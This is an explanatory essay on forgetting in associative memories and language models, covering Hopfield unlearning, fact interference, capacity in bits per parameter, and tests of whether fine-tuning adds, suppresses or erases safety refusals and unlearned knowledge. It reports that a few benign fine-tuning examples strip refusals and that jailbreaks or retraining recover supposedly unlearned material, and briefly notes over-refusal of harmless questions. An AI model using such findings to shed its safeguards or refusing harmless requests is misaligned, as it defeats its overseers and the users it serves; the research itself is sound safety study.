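McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly suggested in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995) that the brain uses a form of replay, in which the hippocampus stores a new memory quickly and later reinstates it so that the neocortex can learn it slowly alongside older material.

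French describes an experiment on rats which suggests that things learned together are remembered differently from things learned one after another. Some rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, and then after 40 seconds again. They relearned the 40-second delay no faster than they had first learned it, as if nothing of the first training was left. Other rats learned both delays together at the start and could later switch quickly from one to the other.

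### Hopfield's unlearning

Replay strengthens the items we want to keep. Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983), in *'Unlearning' has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, instead weakened the states that the network settled into. They started the network in a random state, let it settle into a stable state s, and subtracted a small multiple of ssᵀ from the weights. This update is the Hebbian rule with a minus sign. They repeated the procedure many times.

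In a test on 32 neurons with five stored patterns, the easiest pattern to reach attracted about three times as many random starts as the hardest before unlearning. After unlearning, the ratio fell to 1.4, and fewer starts ended in spurious states. Unlearning makes the stored patterns more equally easy to reach because it weakens the states it lands in, and it lands most often in the patterns that attract the most starts.

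Unlearning also weakens a stored pattern when the network lands in one, but the mixture of three patterns from the previous section shows one reason it should hurt spurious states more. A state's support is the average push that keeps its neurons in place. Ignoring crosstalk from other patterns, this is 1 for a stored pattern and 0.75 for the mixture, so the mixture starts with less support. It also loses support four times as fast when it is unlearned. If we subtract enough of ssᵀ to lower the mixture's support by 0.1, each of the three patterns loses only 0.025, because its overlap with the mixture is 0.5 and this factor enters twice, once for the key and once for the value.

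Hopfield and colleagues illustrate such mixtures with a network that has stored "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey" but recalls "Walter, grey", which it never stored. They warn that too much unlearning destroys the real memories as well.

Unlearning can also raise the capacity. In *Analysis of the Hopfield Model Incorporating the Effects of Unlearning*, Takeuchi, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026) studied a version that subtracts the average correlations between neurons while strong random noise keeps the network from settling into any pattern. They estimate that this raises the capacity from about 0.14N to 0.272N at one setting, and to about 0.4N at the best settings. The gain is very sensitive to the settings, and the exact figures may be off because the estimates rely on approximations.

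In one limit of their model, the new weights are proportional to 2W − W², apart from a small correction. Multiplying a stored pattern by W gives the pattern plus crosstalk. Multiplying by W again gives the pattern plus roughly twice that crosstalk, along with some smaller terms. The gain comes from subtracting the second result from twice the first, which leaves the pattern and cancels most of the crosstalk.

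Outside this limit, unlearning also weakens the signal, but it weakens the noise more. Takeuchi and colleagues reproduce rough formulas for both from an earlier analysis by Nokura. By these formulas, for 0.2N patterns at the same setting, the signal falls from 1 to 0.67 and the noise from 0.45 to 0.21, so the signal-to-noise ratio rises from 2.2 to 3.1. Fachechi, Agliari and Barra (2018), in *Dreaming neural networks*, also strengthened the stored patterns while removing the mixtures. Their network can store N patterns, which they give as the maximum when the connection between two neurons has the same weight in both directions.

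Unlearning also helps when a network's weights are bounded. In Marinari, Rossi and Zamponi (2026), *Dreaming improves memorization in a Hopfield model with bounded synaptic strength*, a heavily loaded network of N = 200 neurons could recall about 0.05N patterns, and the right amount of unlearning roughly tripled that number.

The results without bounds bear more directly on whether forgotten items are still in the weights. Above the Hopfield limit, the network at first recalled nothing, but unlearning brought many patterns back if the load wasn't too high. Unlearning used only states that the network had reached from random starts and never showed it the patterns again, so the information needed to recall them must already have been in the weights.

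This procedure shares only its name with unlearning in language models, which developers use to remove chosen knowledge. Hopfield and colleagues wanted to make the stored memories easier to recall.

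## Do language models store facts this way, and are they nearly full?

Language models are not designed as associative memories, so the results on crosstalk and capacity apply to them only if some part of the model works like a key–value matrix. That part must also be nearly full for a lack of room to explain forgetting.

### Feed-forward layers as key–value memories

A transformer alternates between attention, which brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and feed-forward layers, which process the vector at each token separately. A feed-forward layer takes the inner product of its input x with each of many vectors k₁, k₂, … and applies a simple function f to the results (for example, replacing negative numbers with zero). It then uses these numbers to weight a sum of other vectors:

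output = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + …

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out that this is almost the same formula as for an earlier type of key–value memory. They proposed that each k is a key that responds to a certain pattern in the text, and that its v makes the tokens that usually follow this pattern more likely. A layer typically has four times as many pairs as its input has dimensions, so a model of width 4,096 would have 16,384 pairs per layer. The idea has held up fairly well. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds these pairs nearly as easy to interpret as the output of sparse autoencoders, which are trained separately to split a model's activity into meaningful parts.

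If each fact had a pair to itself, it would be as easy to erase as a pattern in a dense associative memory. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, instead treated the matrix with rows v₁, v₂, … as a single associative memory. Its key is the whole list of numbers f(x·k₁), f(x·k₂), …, so each fact is spread over many rows and shares them with other facts. To test this, they rewrote individual facts. They searched for an output of one layer, at the last token of the subject's name, that would make the model give a new answer, then added one outer product to the matrix so that the subject's key would retrieve that output. We added Rome to the memory that held Paris in the same way. Such an edit shows that we can write a fact into the matrix, but not that pretraining had stored the original fact there.

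A trained model's keys can also reflect what its facts have in common. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) found that in a small transformer, prompts with the same answer had similar keys and values, while an unrelated fact had a clearly separate key and value.

Nichani and colleagues prove that a feed-forward layer with inputs of dimension d and m hidden neurons, which has 2md weights, can store a number of associations proportional to md, apart from logarithmic factors. Their construction raises the overlap between keys to a power, as dense associative memories do, so keys that overlap only slightly hardly interfere with each other.

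They also prove that attention can store facts. In their test problem, the model has to find a subject and a relation (such as "France" and "capital") among irrelevant tokens and give the right answer. A one-layer transformer can answer every question if it has about as many attention weights, or about as many feed-forward weights, as there are facts. So the theory doesn't show where a real model stores its facts. It also assumes random, fixed vectors for the tokens and a separate set of possible answers for each relation.

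Their result for low-rank matrices applies to LoRA. A rank-32 correction to a matrix of width 4,096 has room for about 131,000 associations (32 × 4,096), though logarithmic factors reduce this number.

### New people, old facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tested how learning new facts affects those already learned in a transformer with 44 million parameters. They trained it on short biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and place of residence. Then they fine-tuned it on biographies of new people.

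The model's performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The trained model was confidently wrong about people it had never seen, and the update formula suggests that the damage came first because confident wrong answers make the training steps large. Fine-tuning on more new people made the collapse worse. Replaying old biographies helped the model recover but didn't prevent the initial drop.

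Fine-tuning on people from the original data caused no such collapse. In one experiment, a model was accurate on 8,000 frequently mentioned people but right about half the time on 120,000 rarer ones. Further training on the rarer people raised its accuracy on them to nearly 70%.

Zucchet and colleagues conclude that learning new facts disrupts recall of old ones mainly by changing the feed-forward memories, not the attention patterns that look facts up. Those patterns barely changed during fine-tuning, and the team reproduced the main results in a small feed-forward network with no attention, trained on 8,192 random key–value pairs.

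They don't claim that fine-tuning erased everything. Some accuracy on the original people survived even when the model's average error was close to that of a model that knew nobody. In some runs, performance on the original people partly recovered after the initial drop without the model seeing them again, which could not happen if those facts had been fully erased.

### Where the analogy is loose

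Researchers disagree about which parts of a language model hold its facts. Jia and colleagues describe one line of work that locates them in feed-forward layers, another that stresses attention, and a third that traces circuits across many layers. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models without feed-forward layers could store nearly as many facts per parameter as ordinary ones. This suggests that other parts of a model can store facts too, even if feed-forward layers may be where they usually go.

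Fine-tuning also shifts the keys, so an old fact can become unreachable even if the matrix that stores it hasn't changed.

For these reasons, a matrix model can't predict how many facts a language model will forget. It may still correctly predict *which* facts are at risk, and we can test that without knowing where the facts are stored.

### City-like names and random identifiers

Kaplan and colleagues ran such a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it couldn't, and tested it on other facts it could already recall. Accuracy on these rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When they left out the new facts, accuracy stayed near 96%, so the drop came from the new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

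Training only the feed-forward layers caused the same loss as training the whole model. Training only the attention layers avoided it, but the model learned just 1% of the new facts.

New facts might do this damage by teaching the model to answer confidently whether or not it knows the answer, by using up its remaining capacity, or by interfering with old facts that have similar keys. To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. They made some names from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee" for others. Both kinds of fact require the same answers and, in equal numbers, should use similar amounts of capacity, but only the city-like names resemble places the model already knows.

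The model learned all the new facts, whether they used city-like names or random identifiers. Learning a million facts with city-like names lowered its accuracy on old facts by 39 points. With random identifiers, accuracy fell by only 0 to 4 points at every number of facts from a thousand to a million. Whether the answers were real countries, invented countries or random labels made little difference. In each case, a million new facts lowered accuracy by 38 to 41 points with city-like names and by about 4 points with identifiers.

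In a second experiment, they replaced one or two pieces of each city-like name with pieces of random identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal vectors for the new names were to those for real cities, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Then they trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind:

| Type of invented name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on old facts |
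|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is the best evidence so far that overlap between keys matters in a real language model. Every row has the same number of new facts, and the similarity measured before training puts the four kinds of name in the right order. But the experiments cover one type of fact and mostly one small model, and refusals may behave differently.

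### The forgetting law

To explain these results, Kaplan and colleagues treat the whole model as one matrix memory and ask when crosstalk from new facts will overturn an old answer. Their approximate answer is

chance of forgetting ≈ g( m / (η√(S/d)) )

Here m is the old fact's margin, η is the learning rate and d is the dimension of the vectors. The accumulated overlap, S, is the sum of the squared overlaps between each new key and the old one. The typical size of the crosstalk is η√(S/d), and g is a decreasing function.

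Suppose the crosstalk follows a bell curve and only one competing answer matters. If an old fact's margin is twice the typical crosstalk, its chance of being forgotten is about 2%. Four times as many new facts, or overlaps twice as large, would double the crosstalk and raise that chance to 16%. For a fact with half the margin, the same change would raise the chance from 16% to 31%.

Some evidence suggests that the margin matters. In two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning lowered scores by 11 to 12 points on facts the models knew well. Facts they got right only with some wordings of the prompt presumably have smaller margins, and scores on those fell by 18 to 19 points.

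We shouldn't use the law to calculate rates of forgetting. It assumes that keys stay fixed during fine-tuning, that training steps are small, and that each new fact has its own answer. The last assumption fails badly in these experiments, where a million places share at most a few hundred countries. We also don't know how much each layer contributes to recall. Kaplan and colleagues therefore claim only that the law predicts relative forgetting, which should increase with more overlap or more facts of the same kind.

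If we take the measured similarities as the overlaps, even some of the predicted orderings are wrong. A million random identifiers would have about 40 times the accumulated overlap of 10,000 city-like names (0.45² × 1,000,000 against 0.71² × 10,000), yet the identifiers caused a drop of about 4 points and the city-like names a drop of 10.3. The measured similarity is probably a rough proxy for the overlap where the model stores its facts. It ranks types of name well when the number of facts is fixed, but we can't use it to calculate how many more facts would offset a lower similarity.

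### Why self-distillation protects old facts

Self-distillation uses an earlier copy of a model as its teacher. Kaplan and colleagues saved a copy after the model had learned the question format. While training the model on new facts, they penalised it for moving away from the copy's next-token probabilities. This cut forgetting of old facts from about 15 points to 2. The model still learned 93% of the new facts, compared with 95% without the penalty.

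They also tried to protect old facts by limiting changes to the weights, using several penalties and LoRA. Final accuracy on old facts was 80% to 83% with these methods, compared with 78% for ordinary fine-tuning and 91% for self-distillation. One penalty could raise that accuracy to 87%, but only when the penalty was so strong that the model learned just 44% of the new facts.

The update formula explains the difference. The size of a step on a new fact doesn't depend on any old key, so a penalty on that size treats "Bergadena" and "Loc_fcfb46ee" alike, although only "Bergadena" is likely to disturb what the model knows about Milan. Self-distillation penalises changes in the output probabilities, where crosstalk shows up. This works even if Milan isn't in the training data, because its key resembles Bergadena's, so preventing unnecessary changes to the answers for Bergadena also limits the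 changes for Milan.

If this explanation is right, the penalty should only need to cover plausible answers. In the experiment with 10,000 city-like names, applying it to the 76 most likely tokens at each position reduced the loss from about 10 points to 3, while applying it to 76 random tokens had no effect.

Self-distillation also kept the model's internal vectors for old places more stable. With ordinary training on city-like names, these vectors drifted by about 11% on Kaplan and colleagues' measure. With self-distillation, or with random identifiers, the drift stopped near 5%, roughly the level it had reached by the time the model learned the question format.

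Self-distillation also reduced forgetting during training on ordinary instruction data. After 15,000 examples from Alpaca, accuracy on old facts was 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 points below with self-distillation.

None of this shows that the forgotten facts were erased. Kaplan and colleagues note that interference might damage a model's ability to recall a fact without erasing the fact itself, as in an overloaded Hopfield network.

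### How many bits fit in a parameter?

Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much models can hold by training them on invented biographies, generated at random so that the information in them could be calculated in bits. Models of many sizes levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

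Models need about 1,000 exposures to each fact to store 2 bits per parameter, but with 100 exposures they stored only 1 bit. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the amount of useful knowledge they stored fell by a factor of about 20 at 100 exposures but only 1.3 at 1,000, so the loss at 100 exposures was mostly a failure to learn.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings of random tokens, which a model can predict only by memorising them because they contain no patterns. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision did not increase how much the models could store.

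The number of bits a model can store per parameter depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 for small transformers memorising random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives 2 to 4 for facts and text.

We can use the low end of that range to estimate how much room safety training needs in a model with 8 billion parameters. Suppose the training data consists of 10,000 examples with replies of 200 tokens each, and that storing a reply takes 2 bits per token:

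- Room in the model: 8 billion × 2 = 16 billion bits
- Safety data: 10,000 × 200 × 2 = 4 million bits
- Share of the total: 0.025%

The estimate assumes that each token of a reply contains 2 bits of information that the model couldn't already predict from its general knowledge of language. Refusals resemble one another, so the real figure is probably lower. The estimate also assumes that the model memorises every reply in full, though it only needs to learn which requests to refuse and roughly what to say. A developer might use far more data, but even a million such examples would take up only 2.5% of the model's capacity. If the model could store just 0.7 bits per parameter, the figure Allen-Zhu and Li measured after compressing weights to 4 bits each, the original 10,000 examples would take up 0.07%.

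A large chat model's memory may already be full. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 2 bits per token, the training data contains 30 trillion bits, almost 2,000 times what the model could hold. In their experiments with ordinary text, models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, then increasingly learned general patterns instead. A large chat model has probably passed that point.

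Facts seem to compete for space in real models. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that across 38 models, recall of scholarly references improves with model size and with how often a topic appears in the training data. Larger models mainly gain references on less common topics. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about 1 trillion parameters.

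But a full memory can take in a little new material without losing much. If 4 million bits of safety data displaced 4 million bits of old knowledge, the loss would equal 0.025% of the model's capacity. A general shortage of capacity therefore can't explain a large loss after a small amount of training, unless the training destroys far more than it adds.

The experiments on forgetting point the same way. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, so the answers to Kaplan and colleagues' million facts need under 8 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, their model could hold 3 billion. The model of Zucchet and colleagues was probably far from full too. If its biographies contained about as much information as those of Allen-Zhu and Li, its 64,000 people would take up 3 to 4 million bits, compared with a capacity of 88 million at 2 bits per parameter. Its training was too short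 to reach that rate, but even at a quarter of it there would have been plenty of room. (The small network they used to confirm the result was much more crowded, with about 40,000 bits of answers in 33,000 weights.)

### Are heavily trained models easier to damage?

The best evidence on the other side comes from models trained for a very long time. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, but afterwards it did about 2% worse on several standard tests. They call this catastrophic overtraining. It didn't appear in the 7-billion-parameter version within 3 trillion tokens.

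If the problem depends on the amount of training relative to model size, many current models could be affected. It began in OLMo-1B at about 2,500 training tokens per parameter, and the 7-billion-parameter version was trained on only about 430 per parameter. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has a ratio of nearly 1,900, which is fairly close to the OLMo-1B figure.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, show directly that a shortage of capacity can cause forgetting. They trained models with 6 million parameters on English and Spanish text and then fine-tuned them on Spanish alone. To preserve the models' English, they penalised changes in the models' predictions on text that the models had generated themselves, a form of replay that needs no stored data. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without losing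 English. For a model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, any gain in Spanish came with some loss of English. Larger models pretrained to the same level of performance forgot less.

However, replay made more difference than size, and it also worked on a model that people use. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. With the penalty, the model learned Verilog and kept nearly all its accuracy on tests of science and general knowledge, so it can't have been too full to do both.

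Springer and colleagues also added random noise of a fixed size to their models' weights, in place of fine-tuning, and found that it did more damage the longer a model had been pretrained. This result is harder to interpret. Noise contains no facts, so it can't take space from old ones, but a fuller memory could still be more sensitive to noise because margins shrink as a memory approaches its limit.

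Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) offer another explanation in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. They argue that lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, as developers usually do, leaves the model in a sharper region, where small changes to the weights can raise its error steeply. They also fine-tuned four models, each with about a billion parameters, at different learning rates. Among versions that had learned the new data equally well, those fine-tuned at a lower rate kept more of their general abilities. A limit on room alone wouldn't predict this, since each model had the same number of parameters throughout.

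A model can also become less fragile without becoming larger. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that steering training towards flatter regions of the loss landscape reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics, even though the method was used for only a small part of training. The benefit grew with the amount of pretraining.

Most of these experiments measure general abilities, not refusals. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) comes closer to safety training, because it measures how strongly fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour. That tendency grew with the amount of pretraining data, as we'd expect if models were running out of room. But it also grew with model size, and we'd expect it to shrink if larger models have more room to spare.

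Long pretraining probably makes some models more fragile, and in very small models limited capacity is part of the reason. In models with billions of parameters, I think sharpness and interference explain more of the fragility than a general shortage of capacity does.

### Crowded in one place

A memory can be crowded in one region and have plenty of room elsewhere. Suppose a harmful request and a harmless one have keys with an overlap of 0.95 and need opposite replies. The matrix can separate them only by using the small difference between the keys. For weights of a given overall size, the largest margin it can achieve on both requests is about 22% of the margin for two keys at right angles, so the two requests crowd each other even if the memory stores nothing else.

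Refusals may often be in this position, since a toxicology student and a poisoner can ask about a poison in much the same words. By the forgetting law, such requests are at risk both because their margins are small and because training on one strongly affects the other.

On the same assumptions as before, the 100 Alpaca examples that removed most of the refusals in Guo and colleagues' experiment would take up about 40,000 bits, or 0.00025% of the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model. That is far too little to fill the model, but training on those examples could still overturn refusals if it changes the weights in directions the model also uses to process harmful requests.

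## How could one tell adding, suppressing and erasing apart?

A model's replies may not reveal what safety training did to the old response, because the probability of each reply depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose complying with a harmful request scores 4 and refusing scores 0 before safety training, and refusing scores 5 points more than complying afterwards. The final scores for complying and refusing could be 4 and 9 (adding), −5 and 0 (suppressing) or 0 and 5 (erasing). If these are the only two replies, the model refuses 99.3% of the time in each case.

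### A toy example

Invented scores can illustrate what ordinary training does in a single matrix. Complying again starts at 4 and refusing at 0. With two replies at right angles, as before, each training step raises refusing and lowers complying by the same amount. Putting refusing 5 points ahead requires a shift of 9 in the gap between the scores, so each score moves by 4.5. Complying ends at −0.5 and refusing at 4.5, which means training has cancelled the old answer at that key.

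A second request also starts with a score of 4 for complying and 0 for refusing, but never appears in the safety training. If its key has an overlap of ρ with the trained one, its refusing score rises by 4.5ρ and its complying score falls by the same amount. Refusing scores higher only if 4.5ρ is greater than 4 − 4.5ρ, so ρ must exceed 0.44.

| Overlap with the trained request | Comply | Refuse | Outcome |
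|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the trained request) | −0.5 | 4.5 | Refuses by 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.7 | Refuses by 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 2.65 | 1.35 | Complies by 1.3 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | Complies by 4 |

So one update can cancel an association for one request and leave it mostly intact for similar requests. If we tested only the trained request, we would conclude that training had erased the compliant reply, but that reply still wins for a request with an overlap of 0.3. The request with an overlap of 0.6 looks safe, but a later change of 1.5 points in the margin would make the model comply with it again. After the same change, the model would still refuse the trained request by 3.5 points.

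Some simple memories can erase what they store at a single key. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) tested several on a version of the tone-and-shock experiment. In a memory that corrects its remaining error at each step, presenting the cue alone removed 97% of the learned response. The response didn't return after a delay, although in animals it does. In a memory that uses the Hebbian rule, presenting the cue alone removed none of the response.

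### What each hypothesis predicts

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses a strict definition of erasing, which requires zero mutual information between the model's final weights and the answer. For example, if unlearning truly erases the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way from what they would have been if it had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that date instead.

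We can't directly check which of the three happened in a large model, so researchers look for tests where the hypotheses predict different results, as Kaplan and colleagues did to separate interference from a lack of capacity. The table gives the predictions for pure cases, where only one of the three happened. In the last row, the old item is the refusal, and the hypotheses are about what later training did to it.

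| Test | Adding | Suppressing | Erasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of internal activity | Finds the old item as easily as before | Finds it up to the point where something blocks it | Finds no more than in a model that never had the item |
| Speed of relearning | Fast | Fast, because training only has to lift the block | As slow as learning it for the first time |
| Old items left out of the retraining | Many return if one new response was outscoring them all | Many return if they share one block | They stay lost |
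| Repair of lost refusals | A few examples are enough | A few are enough, or none if a prompt can lift the block | Takes about as many examples as a model without safety training would need |

Most of these tests distinguish erasing from the other two but do little to distinguish adding from suppressing. To tell adding from suppressing, we would have to find the block and remove it. A real model may also give mixed results, as the toy example would.

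### Probes and silent outputs

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. Using probes, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* that an early model trained to forget the Harry Potter books still represented the knowledge about as well as the original model did.

However, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identified a direction in the internal activity of chat models that controls whether they refuse. Harmful and harmless requests differed along this direction in much the same way in the corresponding base models, which don't refuse. Someone who probed only the chat model might conclude that safety training had put the direction there. Running the same probe on a model that never had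 the training, or never had the knowledge, guards against this mistake.

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes. Guo and colleagues took a safety-trained Llama model that had lost refusals after training on Alpaca, and replaced the output of its final layer with that of the model before the Alpaca training. This restored 96.9% of the margin for refusing at the start of the reply. But the final layer's output is already a nearly finished answer, since almost all that remains is to convert it to token scores, so the result is little evidence of whether the damaged model still contained the refusal. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) describes two controls for such replacements. Putting a model's own activity back should change nothing, and activity from an unrelated harmless prompt should not restore refusals. In the paper's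 experiments, the unrelated activity restored almost none.

A probe can also miss information that is still in the model. Deeb and Roger point out that probes do poorly on models treated with one common unlearning method, even though jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training) can still extract the knowledge. A probe reads only the activity that certain inputs produce, and that activity may not reflect everything the weights store.

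A model's failure to produce the unwanted material is even weaker evidence that the material has been erased. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning cut a model's accuracy on such material from 78.90% to zero. Accuracy stayed at 0.03% or less under jailbreaks, other prompt attacks, worked examples in the prompt and rounding of the weights to lower precision. Further training then raised it to 78.21%.

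The format of the question matters too. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested an unlearned model on multiple-choice biology questions, each preceded by an optimised string of text. The model scored 53.9% when they took the answer letter to which it gave the highest probability, but 26.3% when it wrote out an answer. Testing in several formats helps to distinguish missing knowledge from difficulty with one format.

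### Relearning or learning afresh?

The recovery to 78.21% could mean the old knowledge came back, or that further training taught it again. Deeb and Roger note that relearning speed has no reliable baseline, so we can't tell from the number of steps alone whether the information was still there.

Feng and colleagues show how easily this test can mislead. They trained Phi-1.5, a small model, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about 200 invented authors. The model was released before anyone had written the material about these authors, so it had nothing to remember. Its accuracy on questions it hadn't seen still clearly improved, presumably because the questions share patterns that help with guessing. In an unlearning experiment, the same gain would look like returning knowledge.

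One way to test whether knowledge survived unlearning is to give the unlearned model and a control that never had the knowledge the same further training. Only recovery beyond what the control achieves counts as evidence of survival. *UNO* (2025) ran this test on image generators, using a control retrained without the unwanted images. Each generator received the same 20 examples and 50 updates. On a set of celebrity photographs, every unlearned generator regained more than the control. Results on other datasets differed considerably, so a generator's resistance to relearning on one dataset may not carry over to another.

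Deeb and Roger make the test stricter by dividing the facts into five groups, retraining on four and testing the fifth. The facts must be independent, like the years of unrelated events, so that learning some gives no clue to the rest. To check this, they retrained a model on randomly generated birthdays that it had never seen. Its best accuracy on the held-out birthdays was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. The excess is only slightly larger than the margin of error of about 5.5 points, and picking the best of several runs tends to inflate it.

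Creating a control large language model that never had the knowledge would usually require repeating pretraining without it. Using invented facts instead takes less compute, but they may behave differently from facts learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger found that two of their three unlearning methods seemed to remove invented birthdays much more thoroughly than pretrained facts.

They also tried the opposite control, a model in which they knew facts were hidden. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to stop giving some of them. The first half was untouched by this second step, so the birthdays had to still be there. Accuracy fell to 35% on the hidden birthdays and was 82% on those the model was supposed to keep. Retraining on some of the hidden birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%. The test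 can therefore detect hidden facts even when only some facts are hidden. It might still fail if each fact had its own block in a different part of the model, because removing one block would not restore the other facts.

Slow relearning doesn't prove erasing either. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found that some recovered little because their general behaviour had collapsed. Such a model learns everything badly, so the test also needs to check unrelated abilities. A model that starts with a lower score also has more to gain, so *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares versions that have almost the same accuracy before retraining.

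### Can quick repair show that refusals survived?

Lost refusals are often easy to restore. Guo and colleagues needed 10 safety examples to bring the attack success rate back to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 after training on 5,000. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) used a single refusal to repair models that had been trained on harmful examples. Which model had written that refusal made a difference of only one or two percentage points.

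Quick repair may mean that the refusals were still in the weights, or only that refusing is easy to learn. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) found that a few hundred safety examples, mixed into ordinary instruction training, were enough to make models considerably safer. That is more than the 10 used in the repair, but the models and training differed too much for a direct comparison. Guo and colleagues repaired only models that had been safety-trained before, so the missing control is a model with the same Alpaca training but no safety training. If 10 examples taught that model to refuse just as well, quick repair would not be evidence that the old refusals had survived.

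They also tried starting the model's reply with an apology, which changes no weights. They argue that a fixed opening contains no safety knowledge, so whatever it brings back must have survived. A base model might also continue an apology with a refusal, though, because that is how such sentences usually go on. Their comparison of two Llama models is more persuasive:

| Safety examples before the Alpaca training | Attack success rate after the Alpaca training | With the apology |
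|---|---|---|
| 256 | 85.7% | 34.9% |
| 10,000 | 59.6% | 2.1% |

Both models had the same Alpaca training and the same opening apology. The apology removed about 96% of the unsafe answers in the model with more safety training and 59% in the other, so some effect of the earlier safety training had probably remained.

A repair also has to be selective, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* reports that too many safety examples make models reject harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds. Counting refusals directly also helps. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, a test for explicit refusals and an automatic safety rating disagreed on about a tenth of 91,090 replies. Most of the replies they disagreed on were rated safe but contained no recognisable refusal.

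### A network small enough to check

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied suppression in a network where they could trace every contribution. Their network is an autoencoder whose input is a list of 16 features, each present 10% of the time. An encoder compresses the features into 4 numbers, and a decoder reconstructs all 16 from those. The features therefore have to share directions, and in the main experiment two of them, A and B, point in exactly opposite directions.

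With the encoder fixed, Samanta and colleagues trained the decoder to keep its output for B small while still reconstructing the other features. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a random input with B gets a higher output for B than a random input without it. After suppression, AUROC averaged 0.505 across 100 networks, where guessing gives 0.5. They then restored only the bias, a constant added to B's score, in each network. AUROC rose to 0.815, not far below the 0.853 that a matched set of 30 networks had reached before suppression.

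An example with invented numbers shows how one bias can do this. Suppose B raises the score by 0.5, A lowers it by 0.5, and suppression has set the bias to −1. The score is then −0.5 when only B is present and −1.5 when only A is. The output layer turns negative scores into zero, so the output is zero in both cases. If the bias goes back to 0, the scores become 0.5 and −0.5, and only B produces a nonzero output.

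Samanta and colleagues also tried another repair, which ignored the score's minus sign. In the example, this would give 0.5 for B and 1.5 for A. The output for B became much larger, but AUROC fell to 0.159 because the output was now usually larger when B was absent than when it was present. A test that used only inputs containing B would have counted this as a recovery. Even the successful repair was partial. At a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the repaired network detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

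Because the encoder was fixed, the information about B had to survive in the 4 numbers. When Samanta and colleagues also trained the encoder, at the same learning rate as the decoder, restoring the bias no longer worked. AUROC was 0.501, compared with 0.820 for the same 30 networks with a fixed encoder. The encoder's vector for B had shrunk from a length of 0.2 to 0.0023, and a linear probe did barely better than guessing.

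Training had not completely erased the trace of B, although that result looks like erasing. A more flexible probe, built from decision trees, still scored 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression. The remaining trace was very faint, since a little noise in the 4 numbers lowered the score to 0.502.

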